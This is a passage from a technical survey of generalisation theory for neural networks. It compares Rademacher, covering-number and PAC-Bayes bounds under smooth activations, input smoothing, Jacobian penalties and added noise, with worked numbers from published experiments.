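The proofs of the norm-product bounds for deep ReLU networks use positive homogeneity to move the length of each row of W outside the activation. Vardi and colleagues avoid that assumption by using the fact that φ(vz)/v has the same Lipschitz constant as φ for every length v > 0. They then bound the complexity of all such functions at once, which introduces the factor ln^(3/2) n, about 36 at n = 50,000.

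Weight decay limits the Frobenius norm, so its guarantee for networks with one hidden layer does not depend on the width, whether or not the activation has a corner. The spectral penalty that Yoshida and Miyato tested limits only the largest singular value, and for ReLU networks any guarantee based on that alone must depend on the width.

### When the spectral norm is enough

Now suppose that φ equals its Taylor series a₁z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + … for all |z| ≤ Bb, where B again limits the spectral norm. Vardi and colleagues prove that

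R ≤ A·φ̃(Bb)/√n, with φ̃(z) = |a₁|z + |a₂|z² + |a₃|z³ + …,

at any width and in any input dimension, as long as the series for φ̃ converges.

The proof bounds each power separately. The j-th power of w·x is a linear function of all products of j coordinates of x, and these products form a vector with norm ‖x‖^j. The matrix that maps this vector to the hidden units is part of a larger matrix built from j copies of W. The larger matrix has spectral norm at most B^j, so the smaller one does too. The argument for linear predictors then gives a bound of |a_j|·A(Bb)^j/√n for the j-th power.

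For a polynomial of degree k, the bound grows like (Bb)^k. This is reasonable, because the scores themselves can grow that fast. The error function erf(rz), a smooth S-shaped curve that steepens as r increases, has

φ̃(Bb) ≤ (2rBb/√π)·exp((rBb)²).

Integrating it gives a smoothed ReLU, φ(y) = ½(y + ∫₀^y erf(rz)dz), for which

φ̃(Bb) ≤ Bb/2 + (r(Bb)²/√π)·exp((rBb)²).

This activation differs from the true ReLU by at most 0.28/r, so it approaches the ReLU as r grows. The table shows the resulting guarantee for A = Bb = 1, n = 50,000 and a ramp loss of width 1. It uses the exact value of φ̃, which is smaller than the value given by the simplified formula.

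| Sharpness r | Largest difference from the ReLU | Complexity term, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 195 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 3 × 10³⁷ |

The guarantee is strong for a heavily rounded ReLU but vacuous by r = 4. Larger weights have the same effect as a sharper corner, because the exponential depends only on the product rBb. GELU's rounding is fixed, but its φ̃ is about 2 × 10²¹ at Bb = 10. Although tanh is smooth everywhere, the theorem stops applying to it once Bb reaches π/2, because the Taylor series no longer converges.

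Vardi and colleagues extend the theorem to deeper networks only for activations that are pure powers, φ(z) = z^k. For k = 2 and depth 10, the bound is A·B^1022·b^512/√n. At B = 1.1 and b = 1, the factor B^1022 is about 2 × 10⁴². Some factor of this kind is unavoidable, since repeated squaring can produce scores that large.

### Can a tiny rounding explain generalisation?

For a trained ReLU network with m = 10,000 and A = 1, replacing the ReLU with its smoothed version changes no score by more than 0.28·√m/r, so r = 2,800 keeps every score within about 0.01 of its original value. With a ramp of width 1, the generalisation gaps of the two networks then differ by at most about 0.02. Yet the theorem gives a width-free guarantee based on spectral norms for the smoothed class, and no such guarantee exists for the ReLU class.

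At Bb = 1, that guarantee is a number with about 3.4 million digits. The sharpness needed for a given accuracy also grows like √m, so if we use the smoothed network to approximate the original, the bound depends on the width again, this time inside an exponential.

The lower-bound construction leads to the same conclusion. It needs a δ of only about 8ε/(A√m), and the rounding has little effect while δ is larger than 1/r. With r = 2,800, ε = 0.1, A = 1 and Bb = 2, the smoothed network can still shatter a number of points proportional to its width, up to a width of about 5 million. So a tiny rounding cannot explain generalisation at ordinary widths. A rounding as wide as the typical input to a unit could have a substantial effect, but ReLU networks generalise well without it.

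With other norms, the bounds barely change when the corner is rounded slightly. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (Li, Ma and Wu, 2020) multiplies each hidden unit's absolute output weight by one plus the sum of the absolute values of its input weights and offset, then adds these products over all hidden units. The paper's bound on R is proportional to this norm and to a constant that depends on the activation, which is 1 for the ReLU and about 2.7 for GELU. For the smoothed ReLU, the paper's formula gives a constant of at most 1 + 0.85/r, which tends to the ReLU's value as the corner sharpens, so smoothing brings no gain under this norm.

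Sharing weights can also make a bound on the spectral norm sufficient, even when the activation function keeps its corner. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to many patches of the input, so the entries of W cannot all be independent random signs. For one such layer followed by a linear output, Vardi and colleagues prove that R is at most √(2q)·ABb/√n, where q is the largest number of patches that contain any one input coordinate. For 3 × 3 patches moved one pixel at a time, q is 9.

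### Starting weights and later results

Networks start training from random weights W₀, not from zero. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, limit the spectral norm of W₀ to B₀ and the Frobenius norm of W − W₀ to B. For one hidden layer and an H-smooth activation with Lipschitz constant 1 and φ(0) = 0, they prove that, up to logarithms,

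R ≤ (1 + Ab·(B₀ + (H + 1)·B·(1 + B₀b)))/√n,

provided that Bb is at least 2. Neither the width nor the input dimension appears. The price of a sharp corner is also far lower than in the theorem based on Taylor series: the smoothed ReLU has H = 0.56r, so the bound grows in proportion to r.

Magen and Shamir did not know whether their result needs smoothness. *On the Sample Complexity of Two-Layer Networks* (Daniely and Granot, 2022) shows that smoothness matters little. It proves that about A²b²(B² + B₀²)/ε² examples suffice for any Lipschitz activation that acts on each unit separately, including the ReLU, with only logarithmic dependence on the width. The proof counts the bits needed to describe a network approximately. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, 2026) has since removed the smoothness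 assumption from the Rademacher approach as well.

Whether the activation acts on each unit separately matters much more. Daniely and Granot construct a Lipschitz activation that mixes the units, and the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to the width. Magen and Shamir go further, using a fixed Lipschitz function of the whole vector Wx. They choose W₀ so that W₀x identifies the training input x, then make a small change to W that encodes the full list of labels in Wx. The fixed function uses both to look up the right label. This works for any number of points, even when the spectral norm of W₀ is only 2.8ε.

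A similar construction works when the function is a convex loss. Stochastic gradient descent then learns from about (B/ε)² examples, even though uniform convergence fails over the class. Analysing the training method can therefore give a guarantee that analysing the whole class does not.

For deep networks initialised at zero, Magen and Shamir prove that it is enough to bound the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others. The result holds at any width and depth and allows the ReLU. However, the number of examples required is (LB/ε)^(c(LB/ε)²), where B is the bound on the first layer, L is the product of the other bounds, and c is a constant. At LB/ε = 10, this is 10^(100c).

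Smoothness also appears to matter in the infinite-width limit, where training behaves like a kernel method. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2025) prove in *Beyond ReLU* that, for inputs on a sphere of dimension d, the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network with offsets corresponds to functions with about (d + 1)/2 derivatives, while the kernels for GELU, SiLU and tanh correspond only to infinitely smooth functions. Any infinitely smooth rounding of the ReLU has the same effect, however slight it is. But the smoothed ReLU's kernel approaches the ReLU's as r grows, so the two predictors become indistinguishable for a given training set.

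Many proofs make the separate assumption that the training loss is smooth in the weights, meaning that a small change in the weights causes a proportionally small change in the loss's gradient. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample for a shallow ReLU network with a smooth loss, so results that rest on this assumption do not automatically apply to ReLU networks.

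The best argument for smooth activations is that they approximate smooth targets well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* that depth-7 networks with activations such as GELU or tanh can learn a function of d variables with s bounded derivatives from n samples at the best possible rate, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to a logarithmic factor. Fixed-depth ReLU networks cannot match this rate as s increases, because they are piecewise linear with a limited number of pieces. In an experiment with two-layer networks and a smooth target, test error fell faster with more data for tanh and GELU than for ReLU.

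This advantage does not come from a lower Rademacher complexity. The proof bounds complexity by the number of weights and sets the width so that this number stays below n, up to constants, so it does not cover overparameterised networks. For d = s = 10 and n = 50,000, it also allows a single weight to be as large as order n⁵, or about 3 × 10²³.

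## Smoothing the predictor over its inputs

Rounding the activation function changes every unit in a network. One can instead leave the network alone and average its output over random changes to the input. (Noise can also go into the weights or the hidden layers, with different consequences.) For a predictor f and a noise level σ, the smoothed predictor is

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + v) over v,

where the coordinates of v are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Here σ without a subscript is the noise level, while the σᵢ are still random signs.

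### What averaging guarantees

f_σ changes gradually even if f changes abruptly. A small step in x shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by the same step, and two such distributions overlap almost entirely when their centres are much closer than σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, state this precisely and credit the result to two follow-up papers. If f takes values between 0 and 1, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then Φ⁻¹(f_σ(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. The slope of Φ never exceeds 0.4, so f_σ itself has Lipschitz constant at most 0.4/σ, or 0.8/σ if f ranges from −1 to 1.

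Cohen and colleagues use input smoothing to protect classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to cause an error. Their smoothed classifier returns the class that the original classifier picks most often under noise. If there are two classes and the original classifier picks the more frequent one with probability q, no perturbation shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(q) can change the smoothed prediction. With σ = 0.5 and q = 0.99, this radius is 1.16. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier, because some linear classifiers change their prediction just beyond this one.

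The guarantee covers a prediction's stability, not its correctness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a classifier that is confidently wrong on an input stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. The paper defines robust accuracy as the probability that a prediction is both correct and unchanged by every allowed perturbation, whereas ordinary accuracy requires only that it be correct. The two can move in opposite directions. On ImageNet, the ordinary accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

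A lower Lipschitz constant also does not necessarily mean a lower Rademacher complexity. For a linear predictor, the noise averages out exactly, so f_σ = f and the complexity stays the same.

### Input noise as a gradient penalty

Training on noisy inputs averages the loss, not the output. For the squared loss and small σ, a second-order expansion shows what this does:

f(x + v) ≈ f(x) + v·∇f(x) + ½·vᵀHv,

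where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Now subtract the label y, square, and average over v. Odd powers of v average to zero, (v·∇f)² averages to σ²‖∇f‖², and vᵀHv averages to σ² times the trace of H. Up to terms of order σ⁴,

average of (f(x + v) − y)² ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²·‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²·(f(x) − y)·trace(H).

The last term vanishes wherever f fits the label exactly, leaving a penalty on the squared length of the gradient. With σ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 2, the noise adds 0.04 to the loss. For a network with several outputs, the penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

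For other losses, the coefficient of ‖∇f‖² is σ²/2 times the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score. The logistic loss has a second derivative of 1/4 at margin 0 but only 0.007 at margin 5. Input noise therefore hardly penalises the gradient on examples the network already classifies confidently, whereas an explicit Jacobian penalty applies to them in full.

### Kernel-convoluted networks and mixup

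Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Kernel-convoluted Deep Neural Networks with Data Augmentation*, use Rademacher complexity to analyse the smoothed predictor f_σ, which they call a kernel-convoluted model. They combine this model with mixup, which replaces each training input xᵢ with (1 − λ)xᵢ + λxⱼ for a randomly chosen xⱼ and blends the labels in the same proportions. Mixup encourages the network to behave linearly between training examples, and input noise smooths it around each one.

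They assume a symmetric kernel (such as Gaussian noise), bounded inputs, and predictors and a loss that are Lipschitz. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1 and have Lipschitz constant G. With probability at least 1−δ, the smoothed predictor with the lowest training loss has a test loss that exceeds the lowest in the original class by at most

4G·R(F_σ) + 6·√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) + O(σ),

where F_σ is the class of smoothed predictors. The O(σ) term is the price of averaging away real detail, and mixup adds a further term of order λ.

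This could explain an improvement only if R(F_σ) were well below R(F). But for ReLU networks with limited spectral norms, the bound on R(F_σ) is the bound on R(F) multiplied by 1 + 3cσ/b, where b is the largest Euclidean norm of any input and c is roughly the average norm of the noise at σ = 1. CIFAR images have 3,072 pixel values, so c is about 55. If those values lie between 0 and 1, b is at most about 55, and σ = 0.01 multiplies the bound by at least 1.03. The theorem therefore shows that a little smoothing does little harm, but it doesn't show that smoothing helps.

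The experiments used a ResNet-34 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01. The table gives ordinary test accuracy in per cent for the best of several noise settings in each case.

| Data | Plain training | Input smoothing | Mixup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.01 | 95.06 | 96.11 | 96.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.44 | 75.34 | 78.47 | 79.12 |

With smoothing alone, the network classified five more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Mixup improved accuracy far more, but the theorem does not explain that gain either. To keep the usual 1/√n rate, λ must shrink to the order of 0.0045 at n = 50,000, whereas the smaller of the two blending weights averaged 0.25 in these experiments. Smoothing had a larger effect on robust accuracy. Under an iterated attack using the network's own gradients, adding smoothing to mixup raised accuracy from 51.8% to 56.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 25.2%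 on CIFAR-100.

### Penalising the Jacobian directly

In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, Wu and Li (2024) add the squared Jacobian norm to the training loss. To first order, an input perturbation of length ε raises the loss by at most ε times the length of the loss's gradient, which the Jacobian limits. The penalised loss therefore approximates an upper bound on the worst loss within distance ε of the input.

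Their Rademacher bound covers fully connected ReLU networks with p weights, a limit on the total norm of the weights, and a mean squared Jacobian norm of at most r on the training inputs. If a is the mean squared length of those inputs, the complexity of the ordinary cross-entropy loss is at most

12·√(2ra)·√(p/n)·(√(log term) + 1.25).

A smaller Jacobian lowers this bound, but the bound is still large for overparameterised networks because of the factor √(p/n). The proof also treats the class as fixed, although the training inputs determine which functions belong to it. Using a grid of values for r, like the grid of radii for linear predictors, would not fix this, because the class would still depend on the sample for each value of r.

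Wu and Li bound the complexity of the Jacobian norm itself to cover the robust loss as well. Their proof assumes that the Jacobian varies in proportion to the weights. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian can jump when a tiny change in the weights switches a unit on, so the proof has a gap.

They trained five-layer networks on 1,000 MNIST images and attacked them with perturbations of length up to 0.5. All accuracies are in per cent.

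| Penalty strength | Squared Jacobian norm | Ordinary accuracy: training / test / gap | Robust accuracy: training / test / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 100 / 89.5 / 10.5 | 81.8 / 69.2 / 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 100 / 93.3 / 6.7 | 100 / 86.7 / 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 99.4 / 93.6 / 5.8 | 98.9 / 87.6 / 11.3 |

The penalty nearly halved the ordinary gap but barely changed the robust gap. The weaker penalty widened the robust gap, because it raised robust accuracy more on the training images than on the test images. The weaker penalty would therefore look harmful if judged by the robust gap alone, although it raised robust test accuracy by 17.5 points.

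The network has about 109,000 weights, and MNIST images with pixels between 0 and 1 have a mean squared length of about 90. Even with the logarithmic term set to zero, the bound is about 75,000 without the penalty and 3,700 with the stronger penalty. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a cross-entropy of 2.3, so the bound is vacuous in both cases and its fall does not explain the smaller gap.

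### Too many directions

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) summarises a common view that the generalisation gap scales with Rademacher complexity, which scales with the Lipschitz constant. This leaves out how slowly the complexity falls with the sample size n when the class is restricted only by its Lipschitz constant.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) works out the covering number of all functions of d inputs with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant L. The inputs are scaled so that no two examples are more than distance 1 apart.

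1. Choose grid points so that every possible input lies within η/(8L) of one of them. This takes at most (1 + 16L/η)^d points.
2. Round the function's value at each grid point to a multiple of η/4. Neighbouring points have similar values, so once one rounded value is known, the next has at most five possibilities.
3. Two functions with the same rounded values differ by at most η/2 everywhere. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore roughly ln 5 times the number of grid points.

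For d above 2, Dudley's entropy integral turns this into a Rademacher complexity bound of order (1 + L)·n^(−1/d). MNIST has d = 784 and n = 60,000, so n^(−1/d) is about 0.99. Halving this factor would take 2^784, or about 10^236, times as many images. Functions with values between −1 and 1 already have a complexity of at most 1, so the bound adds nothing.

A sharper proof would not help in general. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, note that random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are very likely to be at least distance 1 apart. A function with Lipschitz constant 2 can then fit any assignment of +1 and −1 to these points, so the class of such functions has Rademacher complexity 1.

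Gaussian smoothing does not remove this freedom. With 60,000 such points in 784 dimensions, f can give every input the random sign of the nearest training point. At σ = 0.1, the noise has length 2.8, nearly three times that of the inputs. But the probability that a noisy training point is closer to a given other training point than to its original position is at most Φ(−5). Summed over all the other points, this is less than 0.02, so the smoothed function still has a correlation of at least 0.96 with the signs.

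Enough noise does eventually restrict the class, and by more than its Lipschitz constant suggests. One can write f_σ(x) as an average of f(v)·w(v) over noise v centred at the origin, where w is the ratio of the normal density centred at x to the one centred at the origin. The mean square of w is exp(‖x‖²/σ²). Applying the argument for linear predictors to these weights gives

R(F_σ) ≤ exp(b²/(2σ²))/√n

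for all functions f between −1 and 1, in any dimension. At n = 60,000 this is below 1 only if σ exceeds about 0.3b. A typical MNIST image has length 9 or so, which means a noise level of nearly 3 in every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

### Data near a low-dimensional set

Most combinations of 784 pixel values look like static, and images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) makes this precise with Rademacher bounds that depend on the doubling dimension of the data. A set has doubling dimension k if 2^k balls of half the radius are enough to cover any ball in it. The paper also covers data that lie only close to a set of low doubling dimension. The rate then depends on k instead of the number of pixels.

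Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 for the effective dimension of MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet.

| Data | Dimension | n | n^(−1/dimension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all pixels | 784 | 60,000 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, effective dimension | 40 | 14 million | 0.66 |
| MNIST, effective dimension | 11 | 60,000 | 0.37 |

The reply improves the rate, since halving the rate factor for MNIST now takes about 2,000 times as much data instead of 10^236 times. But the factor 1 + L remains. Suppose some images of different classes are only a fifth of the data's diameter apart, and the predictor must score +1 on one and −1 on the other. Then L is at least 10, and the product of the two factors is about 4. Even without the theorem's constant, reducing the product to 0.1 would take 110^11 examples, or about 3 × 10^22. A useful bound needs some restriction on the predictors besides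 smoothness over their inputs.

### Fitting noise smoothly takes parameters

The number of parameters is one such restriction. Bubeck and Sellke consider any class of functions with p bounded parameters whose outputs vary in a controlled way with those parameters. They assume that the labels contain noise of variance τ², and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry: a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays from its mean by much more than L/√d. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on spheres qualify when scaled so that inputs have length about 1, as do mixtures of not too many of them. With high probability, every function in the class with a squared training error of at most τ² − e then has

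Lipschitz constant ≥ (e/τ)·√(nd/p), up to constants and logarithms.

When the labels are random signs, the proof bounds the probability that any function in the class fits them all. A fixed function that stays close to its mean cannot be near +1 on half the inputs and near −1 on the other half, so it fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. If nd/L² is much larger than p, probably none of them fits all the labels.

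So a network with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 needs about nd parameters to fit noise, whereas n are generally enough without requiring smoothness. The same counting argument gives a Rademacher complexity of order L·√(p/(nd)), plus a term of order 1/√n. Smoothness allows d times as many parameters before the bound becomes vacuous. With 60,000 images, an effective dimension of 11 and L = 1, that limit is 660,000 parameters, ignoring constants, and the bound is vacuous for larger networks.

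Bubeck and Sellke suggest, with many caveats, that this may explain why robust networks have to be large. In other researchers' earlier experiments on MNIST, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. The law predicts between 1 and 10 million parameters, depending on the effective dimension.

Without assuming isoperimetry, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant for arbitrary bounded inputs that is of order √(n/p), without the factor d. They also show that any function that fits the noisy data needs a Lipschitz constant of order n^(1/d). In 784 dimensions n^(1/d) is 1.01, so in effect this second result does not rule out smooth functions that fit noise.

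### Robust error and weight norms

Adversarial training fits the worst perturbation of each training input, so the natural measure of its success is the robust gap, the difference between robust test error and robust training error. The Rademacher theorem applies to this gap if we replace the ordinary loss with the worst loss within distance ε of the input. For the class of all Lipschitz functions and the squared loss, More and colleagues prove that this replacement at most doubles the complexity of the loss class. This holds because the largest and smallest values of a Lipschitz function f within distance ε of x are also Lipschitz functions of x, and the worst loss occurs at one of them.

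Networks with limited weights are harder to analyse, because each network has its own worst inputs and a layer-by-layer proof needs fixed ones. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, solve this by comparing two networks at a single perturbed input, where their ordinary losses differ by at least as much as their worst losses do. They then cover the weight matrices instead of the layers' outputs. For networks of depth D and width m whose Frobenius norms multiply to at most P, the adversarial complexity is of order

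(b + ε)·m·√(D·ln D)·P/√n.

The lower bound has the same form without the factors for width and depth, so the dependence on b + ε and P is unavoidable in the worst case.

They trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 88 models in all. The adversarial attacks changed each pixel by up to 8/255. These are the error rates, in per cent, for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Error measured | Training error | Test error | Gap |
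|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | robust | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | ordinary | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | robust | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The robust gap in the second row is zero because the robust error is 100% on both the training and test sets. Adversarial training eliminated the robust training error, but it left a robust gap of 59 points and more than doubled the ordinary gap.

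Xiao and colleagues connect the wider gaps to the weights. For all four VGG architectures and both data sets, adversarial training produced a larger product of Frobenius norms relative to the margin. This is consistent with the rise in the ordinary gap from 10 to 26 points, but it cannot explain why the same network's robust gap is 59 points, since both gaps are measured with the same weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute that difference to the other factors in the bound, including ε. However, if pixels range from 0 to 1, raising ε from 0 to 8/255 increases their bound by only about 3%. Most of the difference between their bound and the ordinary one comes from the factor m, which the covering argument introduces.

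In these experiments, stronger weight decay reduced the norms and narrowed the gap, but it also made the training data harder to fit, and training failed completely at a strength of 0.01. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds exceed 10⁹ for the CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence that norms matter for robust generalisation is the correlation across trained models. That correlation does not separate the effect of large weights from other effects of adversarial training.

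## Adding noise to the weights or between the layers

Smoothing a network over its inputs does not stop later layers from amplifying small differences. In the covering argument of Bartlett and colleagues, an error at one layer is multiplied by the spectral norms of all the layers above it. Adding noise between the layers stops this growth, however large the weights are. Adding noise to the weights instead leads to PAC-Bayes bounds, which can fall below 1 even for networks with many more parameters than training examples. However, these bounds apply to the noisy network, not the one that training produced.

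### Composing simple classes

Composing two simple classes of functions can produce a class of unlimited complexity. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, 2022) gives an example. The first class contains the functions wx, with w and x between 0 and 1, and about 2/ε² functions are enough to cover it to within ε. The second contains only the function 1/y. But the composed functions 1/(wx) can differ by any amount, so no finite number of functions covers the new class.

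The problem can occur even when outputs are bounded. Suppose F contains every function with values between 0 and 0.001, so a single function covers F to within 0.001. Let the next layer be a step function, which outputs 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Although step functions alone can produce only n + 1 patterns on n points, a step at 0.0005 applied to the functions in F produces all 2ⁿ.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the upper layers would rule out both examples. For sigmoid networks, however, that constant depends on the size of the weights, and the resulting bounds can be worse than bounds based on the number of parameters.

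Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani instead add independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every output of a layer before passing it to the next layer. They compare two noisy outputs by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities their distributions assign to the same event.

1. Two normal distributions with standard deviation σ and centres ε apart have a total variation distance of at most ε/(2σ). A cover of the original layer to within ε is therefore a cover of the noisy layer to within ε/(2σ). Without noise this step fails, because two different fixed outputs have distance 1 however close together they are.
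2. Applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase their total variation distance. This is the data-processing inequality. An error at one layer therefore never grows on its way to the output, whatever the weights above it.
3. The errors of separate layers add up and their covering numbers multiply, so the logarithms of the covering numbers add up too.
4. The final outputs are bounded, so two noisy networks that are close in total variation also have similar average outputs. This gives an ordinary cover of the averaged networks, and hence a bound on their Rademacher complexity.

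Step 3 needs a cover of each upper layer that works for any distribution of its inputs. For a noisy sigmoid layer with d inputs and p outputs, Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani prove that the logarithm of this covering number is at most

p(d + 1) · ln(30·d^(5/2)·a^(3/2)/(ε^(3/2)·σ²)), with a = ln(5d/(εσ)),

provided that the layer's inputs are noisy too. The weights can be arbitrarily large. The factor p(d + 1) is roughly the number of weights in the layer, and σ appears only inside the logarithm. With d = 250 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is about 34 for σ = 0.05 and about 1,140 for σ = 10⁻²⁴⁰. Reducing the noise by more than 238 orders of magnitude thus raises the bound on the log covering number by a factor of only 33.

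### Noise too small to change a prediction

Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani tested their bound on sigmoid networks trained on MNIST, with a baseline of three hidden layers of 250 units. All the bounds were vacuous, so they compared how many examples each would need to fall below 1. With σ = 0.05, their bound needed fewer examples than the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and three textbook bounds, based respectively on norms, Lipschitz constants and the number of parameters. The parameter-counting bound needed fewer examples than either norm-based bound.

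The noise bound was better than the best alternative until σ fell to about 10⁻²⁴⁰. But the two best bounds still required on the order of 10¹¹ to 10¹² examples, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Much larger noise, at σ = 0.2, barely changed the networks' accuracy. At σ = 0.3, the generalisation gap was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 without noise.

Adding noise of 10⁻²⁴⁰ to a number near 1 has no effect in standard double-precision arithmetic, because rounding removes anything below about 10⁻¹⁶. On a real computer, the noisy and noiseless networks therefore make identical predictions and have the same generalisation gap, so the noise cannot explain why the network generalises. It matters only to the proof, where it excludes networks that encode information in digits hundreds of places after the decimal point, much as the class of functions between 0 and 0.001 encodes whole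 labellings in tiny differences. A bound that allows every real-valued weight must cover such networks, although training never produces them.

Finite precision excludes them even without noise. The baseline network has about 323,500 weights, ignoring offsets. With 32-bit weights, there are at most 2^(32·323,500) such networks, and the bound for finite classes, √(ln(k/δ)/(2n)), falls below 1 at about 3.6 million examples. That is 60 times the size of MNIST, but far less than 10¹¹.

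Neither count explains why trained networks generalise. Both depend on the architecture and the precision but not on the trained weights, so they give the same complexity term to a network that has learned to recognise digits and one that has memorised random labels. The noise theorem also requires a bounded activation function, which excludes the ReLU.

### PAC-Bayes bounds for noisy weights

A PAC-Bayes bound does depend on the trained weights. As before, P is a distribution over the weights fixed in advance and Q is any other, usually a normal distribution centred on or near the trained weights. Let q̂ and q be the average training and test error rates of networks drawn from Q. With probability at least 1−δ, every Q satisfies

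kl(q̂‖q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1).

Here kl(a‖b) = a·ln(a/b) + (1−a)·ln((1−a)/(1−b)) is the divergence between two coin flips with probabilities a and b of heads. The proof uses the Donsker-Varadhan inequality, as in the earlier argument about averages of predictors. If c is the right-hand side, the theorem implies q ≤ q̂ + √(c/2), but solving for q numerically gives a tighter bound when q̂ is small.

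If P and Q both add noise of standard deviation s to every weight, KL(Q‖P) is again the squared distance between their centres divided by 2s². A larger s makes this term smaller, so the bound is tightest for networks whose training error stays low under a lot of noise, that is, networks at flat minima.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this theorem to obtain an early non-vacuous bound for overparameterised networks. They trained ReLU networks on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then optimised Q by gradient descent, adjusting the centre and noise level of every weight to minimise the training loss plus a PAC-Bayes complexity term. They centred P on the random starting weights and chose its spread from a grid fixed in advance.

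| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, trained network | Test error, noisy network | PAC-Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.161 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.179 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.170 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.186 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.223 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.032 | 0.201 |
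| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.503 | 1.352 |

In the first row, KL(Q‖P) is 5,144 and the right-hand side of the theorem is about 0.094. The noisy network has a training error of 0.028, so solving for q gives a bound of 0.161, while the square-root version gives 0.245. For random labels, the divergence rises to about 201,000 and the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

The bounds are five to six times the test error of the noisy networks. They also rise when the layers get wider, although the test error hardly changes. The bounds apply to networks that draw new weights for every prediction, and these networks make about twice as many errors as the original ones. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that returning to a single deterministic network may require more structure. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) seeks non-vacuous bounds for trained networks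 without modifying them.

### The price of removing the noise

*Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, by Lemire Paquin, Chaib-draa and Giguère, gives an exact expression for the cost of returning to the mean weights. Let L(w) and L̂(w) be the test and training loss of the network with weights w. Let w̄ be the mean of Q, and let L(Q) and L̂(Q) be the average losses under Q. Then

L(w̄) − L̂(w̄) = [L(Q) − L̂(Q)] + [(L(w̄) − L(Q)) − (L̂(w̄) − L̂(Q))].

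This is an identity, because the terms involving Q cancel. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the first bracket, which is the generalisation gap of the noisy network. The second bracket is the generalisation gap of the function that maps each example to its loss at w̄ minus its average loss under Q. Lemire Paquin and colleagues call this difference the Jensen gap.

If the noise is small, the Jensen gap on one example is about −s²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the example's loss with respect to the weights. The correction for removing the noise is therefore about s²/2 times the amount by which the average trace on training data exceeds that on new data. This correction can be small even at a sharp minimum, as long as the loss is equally curved on training and new data.

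Because w̄ depends on the training data, bounding this term again requires uniform convergence. Lemire Paquin and colleagues establish it by bounding the Rademacher complexity of the class of Jensen gaps for all w̄ of length at most B, which they do in three steps.

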